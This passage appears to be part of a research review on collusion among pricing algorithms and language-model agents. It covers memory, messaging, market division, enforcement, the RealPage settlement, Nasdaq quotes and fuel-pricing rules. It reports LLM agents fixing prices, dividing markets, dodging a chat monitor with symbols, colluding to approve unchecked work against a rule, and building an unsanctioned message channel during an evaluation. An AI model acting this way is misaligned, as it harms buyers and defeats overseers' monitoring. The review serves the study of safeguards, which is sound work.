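The two studies differ in what the record of past rounds contains. In Liu and colleagues' games, a player can gain by defecting, so defections happen, and a short history removes them before they accumulate. In Cahyono's task, rejecting the other agent's work usually brought no gain, so colluding pairs had few defections in their history. A short window removed the evidence that approval had brought a gain, and without that evidence GPT-6-Luna went back to following the rule.

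The effect of a longer history also depends on how the agents behave without a record. In Cahyono's task, they obeyed the rule, so forgetting ended the collusion. Agents without a record defected in most of Liu and colleagues' games, which is why cooperation peaked with a short history rather than with none.

For pricing agents, a shorter history could therefore raise or lower prices. Two sellers in a price war might return to high prices sooner if they forgot the war, but two sellers with a long record of high prices might lose their reason to maintain them if they forgot that record. None of these studies varied history length in a market.

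Cahyono ran a small test of memory loss in the market that Fish and colleagues used, with GPT-6-Luna agents that kept notes. In three of five markets, both sellers settled in a band around the monopoly price. When they kept their memory, they stayed there for the next ten periods. When two agents without memory replaced them, both prices were in the band in only one of 30 periods across the three markets. The replacements opened near the highest price their instructions mentioned, which was above the monopoly price, rather than competing, so deleting the sellers' memory made buyers pay more.

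## How do permitted actions and messages affect language-model agents?

A Q-learning seller's action space is the list of prices its designer gives it. A language-model agent can usually write as well, so its action space also includes what it may say, to whom and at what length, and any shared storage it can write to, such as a common file. A seller that can write a sentence can propose a price, promise to keep it and threaten to retaliate, whereas one that only picks from fifteen prices can at most hint at its intentions. It also matters who receives the message. In *Colosseum*, agents with a private channel formed coalitions that gained at their team's expense.

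### Free-form and listed prices

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for two language-model sellers to set prices in a logit market like the standard test market. In one version the sellers could name any price, in another they chose from 21 prices, and in a third they gave a probability for each of the 21 and the program drew one. Both sellers saw a full record of past rounds, including each other's prices. Prices stayed around the monopoly level in all three versions, with five runs of each.

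With Q-learning, finer price grids came with lower profits, probably in large part because the learner had a larger table to fill. A language model has no such table, so the lack of an effect here fits that explanation. But a grid of 21 prices is finer than the standard grid of 15, and the test doesn't show what would happen with only two or three prices.

The sellers' prices depended more on what information they saw than on how they stated a price. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the price index, and so did replacing the full record with a summary. Simply shortening the record did not lower prices. The index fell to 0.13 when the researchers combined hidden prices, summaries and probabilities with decisions only every 50 periods. Individual runs varied widely, so these figures are approximate.

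### Sellers that can chat

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested whether sellers coordinate more when they can talk. In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asks, and a trade takes place when a bid is at least as high as an ask. Five buyers valued a lot of metal at $100, and five sellers had a cost of $80. Each agent could trade one lot in each of 30 rounds. All the agents in this test ran GPT-4.1, and they kept notes between rounds. The researchers ran ten sessions in which sellers could send one message per round to all the other sellers, and ten in which they couldn't. They also tried adding oversight and pressure from a boss to the sessions with chat:

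| Condition | Average trade price | 95% interval | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | $87.71 | 86.18 to 89.69 | $613 |
| Chat | $90.52 | 88.06 to 92.87 | $451 |
| Chat and oversight | $86.24 | 85.15 to 87.30 | $365 |
| Chat and pressure | $96.26 | 95.84 to 96.60 | $378 |
| Chat, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | 95.65 to 96.55 | $450 |

When sellers could chat, they asked for more than $90, which Agrawal and colleagues treat as the competitive price, and their asks became more alike over time. A language model also rated the sellers' private plans as showing more intent to coordinate. But the effect of chat on trade prices was small, and the intervals overlap.

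Sellers that could chat also earned less on average, though this difference is uncertain too. They probably lost trades by asking too high a price. Dividing total profit by the average margin gives about 43 trades per session with chat and 79 without, out of a possible 150. If that rough estimate is right, chat cost buyers more through missed trades than through higher prices.

It is also unclear whether a price above $90 shows collusion in this market. With five buyers, five sellers and one lot each, any price between $80 and $100 lets everyone trade. Cahyono, who tried the same market with GPT-6-Luna, points out that no seller gains by undercutting. In that five-session pilot, all five sellers asked the same price in every round, yet only one session was trading above $92 after 20 rounds. High prices could therefore come from hard bargaining with buyers rather than an agreement among sellers.

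In the oversight condition, sellers were warned that a monitor was reading their chat. If the monitor gave the chat its highest rating for collusion, the program permanently limited every seller's messages to five characters. Trade prices fell by about $4, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the limit from that of the warning. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate with single symbols, such as a downward arrow. Five characters are also enough to name a price, such as 96.50. When the boss sent a message threatening to decommission sellers with low margins, oversight made almost no difference.

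Agents can still communicate when chat is banned. Agrawal and colleagues describe how a seller can lower its ask by one cent to signal that it is willing to cooperate. Agents can also create channels that nobody gave them, so their real action space can exceed the designed one. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) recount in *PROVE* that in July 2026, supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation turned a software repository into a shared message board.

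### Dividing products without talking

Firms can also avoid competing by leaving whole products to each other. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) studied this in a Cournot market where two firms sold two products and could not message each other. In each of 50 rounds, a firm chose how much of each product to make. It saw the previous 15 rounds and kept its own notes. The price of a product was 100 minus half its total output. In the main version, one firm made product A for 40 per unit and product B for 50, and the other firm had the opposite costs.

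Under competition, each firm makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other, and both products sell for 63.3. If each firm makes only its lower-cost product, its most profitable output is 60 units, sold at a price of 70. Each firm's profit then rises from 1,444 to 1,800 per round. Buyers lose 889 in total, a third of their surplus, and the firms together gain 711.

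Lin and colleagues measured market division with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. With two firms, the index runs from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a monopoly, and in this market it is 0.54 under competition. They tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude-3.7-Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, always pairing a model with itself. In a representative GPT-4.1 run, the index reached 1.0 for both products, and buyers kept 72.6 percent of the surplus they would have had under competition. In another 30 GPT-4.1 runs, with three levels of randomness in the model's output and both equal and unequal costs, division was again significantly greater than under competition.

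Many of the models divided the market, but only a few also held back output enough to hurt buyers. For example, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that in runs with older GPT models, firms often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If each firm's 80 units were of its cheaper product, both prices would be 57.5, below the competitive price.

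Firms that had left a product never returned to it, and Lin and colleagues infer that the firms expected retaliation. This is plausible because, in a perfectly divided market, a firm that returned could earn at most 200 more in that round, and the threat of permanent competition would deter it if δ were above 0.36. But the researchers never forced a firm to return to see how its rival would respond. If the rival was making 80 units, returning would bring in at most 50, so a firm had little to gain even without retaliation. The instructions also mentioned that making none of a product could be profitable, which may have encouraged firms to leave.

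### A stated rule and an enforced one

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used this market to test whether a rule against collusion works better when it is enforced. They ran GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six possible pairings, with 90 runs under each of three conditions. One condition had no rule, and in another the prompt forbade collusion and market division. In the third, a program checked the firms' outputs in every round for signs of collusion. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35, 75 or 100 percent of its profit for the round, and as a last resort suspended it from the market. Firms could reduce their penalties by competing again.

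The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A run counts as severe if, for instance, one firm puts more than about 84 percent of its output into one product, compared with 64 percent under competition.

| Firms | No rule | Stated rule | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Both GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Both Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
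| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Share of severe runs | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The stated rule hardly changed the average score, and the score rose when both firms ran GPT-5 Mini. The enforced rule lowered the score in every pairing.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain this by arguing that enforcement deters collusion if the probability of a penalty times its size is at least the gain from colluding. Perfect division earns each firm an extra 356 per round. A 35 percent fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so colluding firms would have to be fined at least 56 percent of the time. With a 75 percent fine, that falls to 26 percent. However, the firms did not simply start complying, since the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines.

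The lower scores alone don't show that buyers were better off, because the score measures which firm made which product, not what buyers paid. Two firms that each made 30 units of both products would charge the monopoly price of 70 and still score 0. The program also checked for outputs that stayed too similar, which might catch such a pair. Firms under enforcement also received a notice about their status in every round, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the fines.

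A stated rule may work better in other markets. Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini sellers in a pricing market responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. The instruction may be easier to follow there because a seller can always comply by charging less. In the Cournot market, a firm has a legitimate reason to favour its cheaper product, so it is harder to tell when doing so becomes market division.

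### A limit that created the collusion

In Cahyono's experiment, a restriction set by the designer caused two agents to collude when checking each other's work. They were told to reject any work that came without its complete record, but records ran from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and a message could hold only 200. An agent earned 10 points whenever its verdict matched the true quality of the work. If the work is correct with probability p, accepting it unseen earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p).

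Luo and colleagues studied a version of the same task and found that agents' work was correct about 87 percent of the time. Accepting the work therefore earned 8.7 points on average, while rejecting it earned only 1.3. Agents gave up more points by following the rule when their work was more accurate.

Changing the character limit on messages had little effect as long as the record still didn't fit. Luo and colleagues ran the model Qwen3.6-27B on ten sequences of six tasks. Both agents accepted unverified work in 40 percent of episodes with a limit of 100 characters, 43 percent with 200 and 52 percent with 400.

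Cahyono then lifted the limit for pairs that were already colluding, so the record fitted and an agent could both follow the rule and earn the reward. For each of three models, Cahyono tested 15 pairs and planted faults in one agent's work for three episodes, giving 45 cases per model. The other agent accepted the faulty work in two cases with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and in none with GPT-6-Luna or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Agents whose memory Cahyono had wiped never accepted it.

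Penalties worked less well while the limit remained. Cahyono took 10 points from an agent each time it accepted unverified work. Accepting then earned 10p − 10 on average, so rejecting was better whenever there was any chance of a fault. The table shows how often both agents still accepted:

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 83% | 100% | 100% |
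| Unexplained penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an explanation | 19% | 82% | 86% |

Enforcement therefore doesn't always work, at least not within the four episodes of this test. The fines in the Cournot market may have worked better because they were often large compared with the gain from colluding and because the program explained them in every round.

Lifting a limit on message length also doesn't guarantee that agents will exchange the evidence. When Luo and colleagues allowed messages long enough for the whole record, Qwen3.6-27B agents still accepted work without a complete copy of it in 47.5 percent of verdicts. The figure was 35 percent when the researchers ignored differences in formatting. Cahyono tested only the narrower question of whether agents would accept work with a planted fault.

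Training can reduce the collusion even if the limit stays. Luo and colleagues found that training Qwen3.6-27B to base its verdicts on evidence cut the share of collusive episodes from 65.0 to 1.0 percent. The agents' success rate at their own tasks barely changed, from 87.0 to 86.5 percent.

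## What happened where real rules limited what sellers could see or do?

Courts, stock exchanges and governments have restricted what sellers can see, which prices they can choose and when they can change them, the same things that experimenters vary. These cases involve real buyers, but none is a clean test of learning agents. People made many of the decisions, often with software that forecast demand or followed fixed rules, and several restrictions tended to take effect at once.

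### RealPage and the landlords' data

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest US provider of software that recommends apartment rents. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage's main products drew on confidential records from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers, applications and occupancy. The government sued in August 2024, alleging that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share this information and to use software that aligned their rents. RealPage settled without admitting wrongdoing. Landlords were free to ignore its recommendations, according to Fortune (2025).

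Here one company saw many landlords' data and advised them all, whereas in the pricing experiments each seller has its own agent, which must learn how its rival reacts. If the company's advice served the landlords' joint profit, rents could rise without any landlord threatening another.

The Justice Department filed its settlement with RealPage on 24 November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026. Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported the approval on 19 May, and WSOC-TV describes a final judgment of nearly 40 pages. The summary of MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval "preliminary", which contradicts the headline. North Carolina's separate case against RealPage continues.

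The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) set these limits:

| What the software does | Limit |
|---|---|
| Recommends a rent | It may use public data and the property owner's own records, but not other owners' nonpublic data |
| Trains its models | Other owners' nonpublic data must be at least 12 months old and not from a lease still in force |
| Estimates local differences | Three existing models can distinguish states but nothing smaller; any other model trained on such data can't distinguish places at all |
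| Limits daily changes in its recommendations | The limit must be the same percentage up and down, and the landlord chooses it |
| Applies a price floor and ceiling | Landlords must be able to let recommendations fall below the floor as far as they rise above the ceiling |
| Accepts recommendations automatically | Each landlord must set its own conditions |

The rules allow narrow exceptions. If a property has less than two years of its own records and its owner has nothing comparable, it may use data from another owner's property, but only one in a different metropolitan area. RealPage may also keep using some market surveys it collected before October 2024.

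### What the judgment hides, and what it leaves visible

The ban on nonpublic data limits what the software can observe, but it still allows public data. These include asking rents, advertised discounts, available units and even what a landlord tells someone posing as a renter. The software can therefore still get roughly the same information as sellers in the standard test market, who observe their rivals' posted prices.

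A seller that can see only advertised rents no longer sees what tenants actually agree to pay. Suppose a landlord advertises an apartment at $2,000 a month but privately offers one month free on a year's lease. The tenant pays an average of $1,833 a month, and a rival that sees only the advertisement doesn't know it has been undercut. Hiding such discounts should make retaliation harder, but it doesn't necessarily prevent coordination, because Calzolari and colleagues' Q-learners still colluded when they saw only a noisy market price.

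The 12-month rule delays information, and the Department chose a year because it is the most common lease length and only about 7 percent of leases run longer. In theory, delay alone would not stop patient sellers from coordinating. By the grim trigger calculation for the standard test market, punishment a year later still deters undercutting if a seller values next year's profit at more than 39 percent of this year's. The geographic limit is a separate obstacle, because a model that can't distinguish places smaller than a state can't learn how rents behave in one city. The Department reasoned that states tend to be larger than the local markets in which landlords compete.

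Other clauses concern the action space. The complaint alleged that RealPage's software treated the price floor as hard and the ceiling as soft, and calculated both from competitors' data. With a floor of $1,800 and a ceiling of $2,200, such software might recommend $2,310 but never $1,710. Now a landlord that allows recommendations 5 percent above the ceiling must also be able to allow them 5 percent below the floor, so both prices are possible. Lower prices can matter even when nobody ends up charging them, as they did when Calvano and colleagues extended their agents' price range downwards.

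The judgment also bars RealPage from artificially lowering the number of apartments that the software aims to rent, which would push up its recommendations. RealPage can't reward landlords for accepting a recommendation or make it harder to reject one. The government can inspect the code, and a monitor will check compliance for three years, which can be extended by 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four.

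A later settlement with Willow Bridge, one of the landlords, has stricter terms, but they don't necessarily apply. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), filed in July, would bar Willow Bridge from using outside pricing software trained on other owners' nonpublic data. It would also bar software with a price floor or a limit on price cuts, unless Willow Bridge or the property's owner set the floor or limit by hand without using competitors' confidential data. However, another clause lets Willow Bridge use any software that meets the terms of the RealPage judgment.

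### Looking for an effect on rents

The judgment is too recent to estimate its effect reliably. RealPage had 180 days after the court entered an interim order to change most of the affected features, and many tenants will have signed year-long leases before the changes. Even a clear fall in rents would not show which limit caused it, because the restrictions on data and features took effect together.

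The best evidence covers the years before the case. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied rents and occupancy in 50 US metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. During the 2008–2010 recession, buildings that adopted pricing software cut rents and filled more apartments than similar buildings. During the 2014–2016 recovery, they charged more and had more vacancies. The recession pattern is hard to explain by coordination, which would have kept rents up, so the software seems to have helped landlords respond to demand.

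Calder-Wang and Kim tested for coordination by estimating how readily renters switch between buildings, then checking whether rents were more consistent with landlords maximising their own profits or their joint profit. Before RealPage bought a competing product in late 2017, the rents of landlords using the same software fitted joint-profit maximisation better. The researchers found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different software. The test was inconclusive for the merged company, which they think may reflect the slow integration of the two products.

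Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing raised rents by an average of $25 a month on about 4.2 million apartments in 2019. That comes to $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives about $1.5 billion. The results suggest that sharing a program mattered, but they don't show that landlords also had to share a pool of data. According to the Department of Justice, the product that RealPage bought relied on data that each landlord entered by hand, yet the assumption that landlords maximize joint profit also fit better among its users. Those entries sometimes included confidential information, however. Calder-Wang and Kim also had no access to the algorithms, so they can't explain how the coordination arose.

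In *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue that the judgment could even raise rents. In their model, a landlord that can see rivals' occupancy raises its rent when they are full and cuts it when they have vacancies. Rivals respond in kind, and this competition lowers rents on average. Hiding occupancy data would remove that competition. They also argue that landlords have little to gain from coordinating when 94.3 percent of apartments are occupied, because a nearly full rival couldn't take many of their tenants.

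The argument about occupancy data assumes that landlords compete once they have it. If the software instead uses the data to maximise their joint profit, hiding it should help renters. Calder-Wang and Kim's results fit joint pricing better than competition for most of the period they studied, but Doane and colleagues are right that the estimated increase, about 1.5 percent of rent, is far smaller than a typical cartel's overcharge. Two of the four have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. Ye's simulations give Doane and colleagues' prediction some support, since sellers earned slightly more when neither could see current demand.

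Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that in October 2026 a court in Tennessee approved payments to end renters' suits against RealPage and about 50 apartment owners and operators. The amounts reflect what the parties were willing to pay to avoid a trial, so they don't measure the harm either.

### State and city bans

Some governments have restricted rent-setting software based on the data it uses. The San Francisco Rent Board's *New law prohibits algorithmic devices used to set rents in San Francisco* describes a ban, in force since October 2024, on software that analyses competitors' nonpublic rental data to advise landlords on rents. San Diego followed with a similar ban in June 2025. According to Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic rent pricing litigation expands under new state and local laws* (2026), tenants in either city can sue for up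 to $1,000 per violation.

A New Jersey law of July 2026 forbids landlords to share the sensitive pricing and vacancy information that rent-setting software uses, according to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *New Jersey bans RealPage-style algorithmic rent-setting* (2026). The group, which campaigns against such software, counts New Jersey as the fourth state with a ban, after California, New York and Connecticut.

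New York's law instead regulates what the software does. It covers programs that collect rental information from several landlords, process it and recommend rents, whether or not the information is public. This is broader than the RealPage judgment, which does not restrict the use of public data. Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025) reports that the law took effect on 15 December 2025 and that RealPage has sued to overturn it. California's law forbids firms to coerce others into adopting prices that a shared pricing algorithm recommends.

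Rents have risen in places with bans, but the increases are weak evidence of what the bans did. The Washington Examiner's *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (2026) cites annual increases of 7.3 percent in New York City and 16.9 percent in San Francisco. Those figures reflect all causes of rent growth, and the same article puts the New York area's housing shortage at more than 400,000 homes. To isolate any effect of the bans, researchers would have to compare these cities with similar ones that had no ban.

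### Dealers who used only half the grid

In the early 1990s, human dealers on the Nasdaq stock market seem to have made their own price grid coarser. Share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, a custom that the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* traces to Spanish dollars that people could split into eight pieces. Dealers posted a price at which they would buy a share and a higher price at which they would sell it. An investor who buys a share and immediately sells it loses the difference, called the spread.

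Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 actively traded stocks. In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never posted prices ending in one, three, five or seven eighths. This left prices a quarter of a dollar apart, so the best available spread was at least 25 cents. Buying and selling 1,000 shares therefore cost an investor at least $250, compared with $125 if the spread had been one eighth.

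Trading activity and other ordinary influences on spreads did not explain the pattern, which raised the question of whether dealers were colluding. *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns* (Kandel and Marx, 1997) used a model to show that dealers could use the missing prices to coordinate. The convention of avoiding those prices is simple to follow, and a dealer who breaks it is easy to spot. The model also implies that spreads can stay above cost under competition when prices move in steps, so a wide spread alone does not prove collusion.

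The convention of avoiding odd-eighth quotes ended abruptly in several stocks. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that after newspapers reported the finding, nearly all dealers in Apple and Microsoft began using odd eighths in unison, and spreads fell by almost half. Christie and Schultz (1999) later examined 67 stocks whose dealers started using odd eighths and 58 whose dealers stopped, in *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks*. The switch often took no more than a day and came with large changes in spreads.

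Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, offered an explanation that did not involve collusion. Brokers often sent customers' orders to a preferred dealer, even when another dealer had posted the best price, so a dealer that narrowed its spread might attract little extra business. Godek also found that the economic characteristics of each stock explained which fractions dealers used. His explanation could account for wide spreads in general, but it less easily explains why dealers changed their behaviour together within a day. But the dealers had all read the same newspapers, so the simultaneous change does not prove they had an agreement.

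Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, studied stocks that moved from Nasdaq to another exchange. Spreads fell immediately for stocks whose dealers had avoided odd eighths, but not for those whose dealers had used all the fractions. If the first group's spreads had been wide because the stocks were costly to trade, they should have stayed wide after the move. The new exchanges also organised trading differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of collusion. Barclay was a consultant to investors suing the dealers.

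Nasdaq allowed smaller price steps for stocks priced below $10. Bessembinder (2000), in *Tick Size, Spreads, and Liquidity*, found that these steps narrowed spreads by two to four cents per share, with the largest reductions where dealers avoided odd eighths. Smaller steps may have been particularly helpful where dealers had been coordinating on a coarser set of prices.

Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found that dealers used the avoided prices more often when they posted anonymously on electronic trading networks. One would expect this if dealers feared retaliation for undercutting under their own names. But dealers chose when to post anonymously, so their anonymous orders may have differed in other ways.

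### A coarser grid by regulation

In the Nasdaq episode, the dealers themselves chose which prices to avoid. In the Tick Size Pilot, from 2016 to 2018, US regulators imposed the limit by raising the minimum step for posted prices from 1 cent to 5 cents in about 1,200 stocks of smaller companies. A comparison group kept the 1-cent step. By then, computer programs did much of the trading.

The comparison group makes this a much better test of the price grid than anything from the 1990s. Spreads widened, and traders offered more shares at the best prices. But it is a poor test of coordination, because a 2-cent spread had to widen to at least 5 cents whatever traders intended.

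Competing traders also had less reason to undercut. If the cheaper of two sellers wins all the business, undercutting is profitable only when their margin exceeds two ticks, and the pilot raised that threshold from 2 cents to 10 cents. So spreads would widen even among traders that had no memory and had never learned to retaliate. Cartea and colleagues' simulations also point to this effect of a larger tick.

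To detect coordination, researchers would need to see how traders respond when one of them undercuts the others. Stocks with spreads already well above 10 cents would be the most useful, because the larger price step alone would be less likely to explain high margins in those stocks.

### When one seller can reprice faster

Sellers can also reach higher prices because one changes its price more often than the other. Brown and MacKay modelled this in 2023, using data from online retailers. Some online sellers use repricers, programs that set a price by applying a fixed rule to a rival's price and typically don't learn. Calder-Wang and Kim cite Brown and MacKay, along with Musolf, for evidence that repricers can raise prices.

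Suppose one seller in the standard test market can change its price once a week, while the other can respond within the hour. The fast seller simply charges whatever earns it the most against the slow seller's current price. The slow seller knows this. If it raises its price by 0.10, the fast seller finds it profitable to raise its own by about 0.04, so the slow seller loses fewer customers than it would if its rival stood still. Solving the demand formula for this sequence gives:

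| | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reprice at the same time | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| One responds to the other | 1.64 | 1.54 | 0.237 | 0.294 |

Both sellers earn more, with an average profit gain of about 0.38. Buyers pay 5 percent more at the fast seller and 11 percent more at the slow one. Yet the sellers make no agreement or threat, because each is maximising its own profit given how the other will respond.

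Such a pair could pass the forced-price-cut test described earlier. If the slow seller cut its price to 1.54, the fast seller would cut its own to about 1.50 and raise it again once the slow seller did. The slow seller would also lose money on the cut. The fast seller would only be making its most profitable response, even though it looks like punishment.

A difference in speed does not explain every price increase. Assad and colleagues studied German fuel stations that adopted pricing algorithms. According to Doane and colleagues, they estimated that margins rose by about 28 percent in two-station markets when both stations adopted the software. The difference in speed should be greatest when only one station has the software, so a rise after both adopt it suggests another cause. The stations may have learned to coordinate, although we can't tell how from the price data alone.

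### Rules on when fuel prices may change

A rule that makes all sellers reprice at the same time should remove the advantage of repricing quickly. In the example above, it would bring both prices back to 1.47. Western Australia has had such a rule since 2001. Fuel stations must report the next day's price to the government each afternoon and keep to it for 24 hours from 6 a.m.

But the rule only delays retaliation, because rivals can respond to a station's price cut the next morning. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, profit tomorrow is worth about 99.99 percent of profit today, so a one-day delay hardly weakens the threat. The government also publishes every station's price, which makes undercutting easy to detect.

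Using 15 years of prices, Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, found that stations in Perth, the state capital, gradually learned to coordinate under this rule over about three years. The largest chains experimented with price increases that others could follow, until the whole market shared a regular pattern and margins had grown. The chains' managers set these prices. Because the study didn't compare Perth with a city without the rule, it shows that coordination is possible under a 24-hour rule, but not that the rule caused it.

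Since 2011, Austria has let fuel stations cut prices at any time but raise them only once a day, at noon. A station that cuts its price can't raise it again until the next noon, so price wars last longer, and the threat of one might deter undercutting. But a chain can no longer test a price increase in the morning and try again an hour later, and drivers know that prices are likely to be lowest shortly before noon.

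Stations can also respond by setting a higher starting price. Obradovits (2014), in *Austrian-style gasoline price regulation*, showed this with a model of two stations and two periods. The stations shift their prices between the periods so that their total expected profit stays the same. Drivers as a group end up worse off because some go to the trouble of waiting for the cheaper period. Using actual prices, however, Dewenter and Heimeshoff (2012), in *Less Pain at the Pump?*, estimated that prices fell under the Austrian rule but found no such effect in Western Australia.

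## Which design choices could serve as safeguards before deployment?

A firm or regulator can test a restriction on a pricing agent in simulation before deployment. Fuel stations in Austria and Western Australia, by contrast, adapted to new rules while drivers were already paying their prices. A restriction makes a good safeguard if it reduces harm in tests, has the same direction of effect on different kinds of learner, leaves evidence that an outsider can check, and doesn't prevent too much useful behaviour.

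| Design choice | Less harm in tests? | Same direction across learners? | Can an outsider check it? | Main cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finer price grid | Often, but prices stay above competitive levels | No clear effect on language models | Mostly, from posted prices | Slower learning | Useful where large price steps hold prices up |
| Shorter memory | Sometimes | No | Only by querying the agent | Agents can't punish overuse of a shared resource | Unreliable alone |
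| Hidden rival prices | Often | No | For private data, but hardly for public prices | Slower response to competitors | Useful for private data |
| Delayed rival prices | Untested | Unknown | As for hidden prices | Slower response to competitors | Needs testing |
| Slower repricing, at the same time for all | In calculations only | Unknown | Yes, from posted prices | Slower response to costs and demand | Promising against learning in the market |
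| Limits on messages | Sometimes | No | Only on channels the operator runs | Agents can't share evidence | Depends on the task |
| Broader exploration | Yes, where untried price cuts keep prices high | No | Only from logs of price probabilities | Random prices during trading | Best for agents without memory |

### The hard cases

Broader exploration is particularly hard to judge as a safeguard. Among memoryless sellers, it usually lowers prices because the sellers discover that they can profit by undercutting each other. But in the prisoner's dilemma, it raised cooperation among patient players with one round of memory, unless the reward for cooperating was low.

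One safeguard is to have sellers explore broadly but give them no memory, so that they can discover a profitable undercut but can't learn to punish one. This has worked in some simulations of Q-learners, though Xu and Zhao's random walk implies that very patient sellers could take impractically long to reach low prices. It is also unclear how to apply this to language models, which do most of their learning before they enter the market.

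Hiding rivals' prices from an algorithm prevents retaliation, but Eschenbaum and colleagues found that any high prices that remain can persist when the algorithm is paired with a new partner. They recommend that authorities watch for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms so that collusion carries over from training to the market.

A list of permitted data may also be too crude. In Possnig's model, whether sellers could learn to compete depended on which of two summaries of past prices they used. Both summaries draw on the same data, so a rule about data would allow either one. To tell them apart, an authority would have to examine how the agent sorts its observations.

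Limiting memory could fail as a safeguard if the limit applied to only one seller, since Siegieda found that prices settled more often when sellers had unequal memories. Siegieda also warns against judging markets by average prices, because an average of 0.42 could come from a mixture of stable monopoly prices, other stable prices and cycles. A safeguard that lowers the average could still make permanent monopoly pricing more common, so tests should report how often each outcome occurs.

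Slower repricing barely weakens the threat of retaliation, but it does slow learning. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) note in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* that Q-learners took about 1.5 million rounds to converge on collusion, and that rematched agents took roughly 40,000 rounds to return to it. If sellers update prices every 15 minutes, as Luo and colleagues assume based on Amazon's pricing tool, the initial convergence would take 43 years and the return to collusion 14 months. With one price change a day, the return would take 110 years.

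This protection depends on agents learning slowly and in the real market. Firms could train their agents in simulation first, and some agents need far fewer rounds. Keppo and colleagues' language-model sellers met the test for stable prices after about 195 rounds, which is just over six months if prices are set daily.

Limiting messages can have opposite effects because agents use messages for different purposes. A limit may stop sellers from agreeing on a price, but in Cahyono's task it led agents to approve work they could not check. Nakamura and colleagues built *Colosseum* partly so that designers can compare models, network layouts and channels before deployment. They found that agents sometimes use messages to plan collusion but then do little harm to the joint task. A test that only counts suspicious messages would therefore overstate the harm.

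### Mapping a trained policy

Another approach is to examine what an agent has learned instead of restricting its inputs. Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose switching off learning and recording the price each firm's agent would charge in every state. These prices determine a *strategy graph*, in which an arrow leads from each state to the next. Every path eventually reaches an attractor, the price pair or cycle that then repeats.

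Eschenbaum and Meylahn looked for features of the graph that distinguish collusion from competition, without using the prices themselves. Three performed best overall:

- *Maximum betweenness* finds the state outside the attractor that the most paths go through, and counts the states whose paths pass through it, including itself.
- *Attractor in-degree* is the number of states that lead directly into the attractor, averaged over the attractor's states.
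- *Average path length* is the mean number of steps from a state to the attractor.

In their market with three prices, there are nine states. One competitive strategy leads from every state straight to the Nash price. A collusive strategy might instead send almost every state to a single punishment state, from which prices return to the monopoly level:

| Measure | Competition | Collusion with one period of punishment |
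|---|---|---|
| Maximum betweenness | 1 | 8 |
| Attractor in-degree | 9 | 2 |
| Average path length | 0.89 | 1.67 |

Eschenbaum and Meylahn then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learners with fifteen prices, at discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. The profit gain correlated with maximum betweenness (0.67), attractor in-degree (−0.67) and average path length (0.57), so each measure accounts for about a third to just under half of the variation in profit. At a discount factor of 0.1, when few pairs colluded, all three had little correlation with profit.

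The correlations had the same signs with a different learning algorithm and five prices (0.66, −0.41 and 0.55). They also kept those signs when Eschenbaum and Meylahn pooled trained pairs with rematched pairs, though the correlation for path length fell to 0.18.

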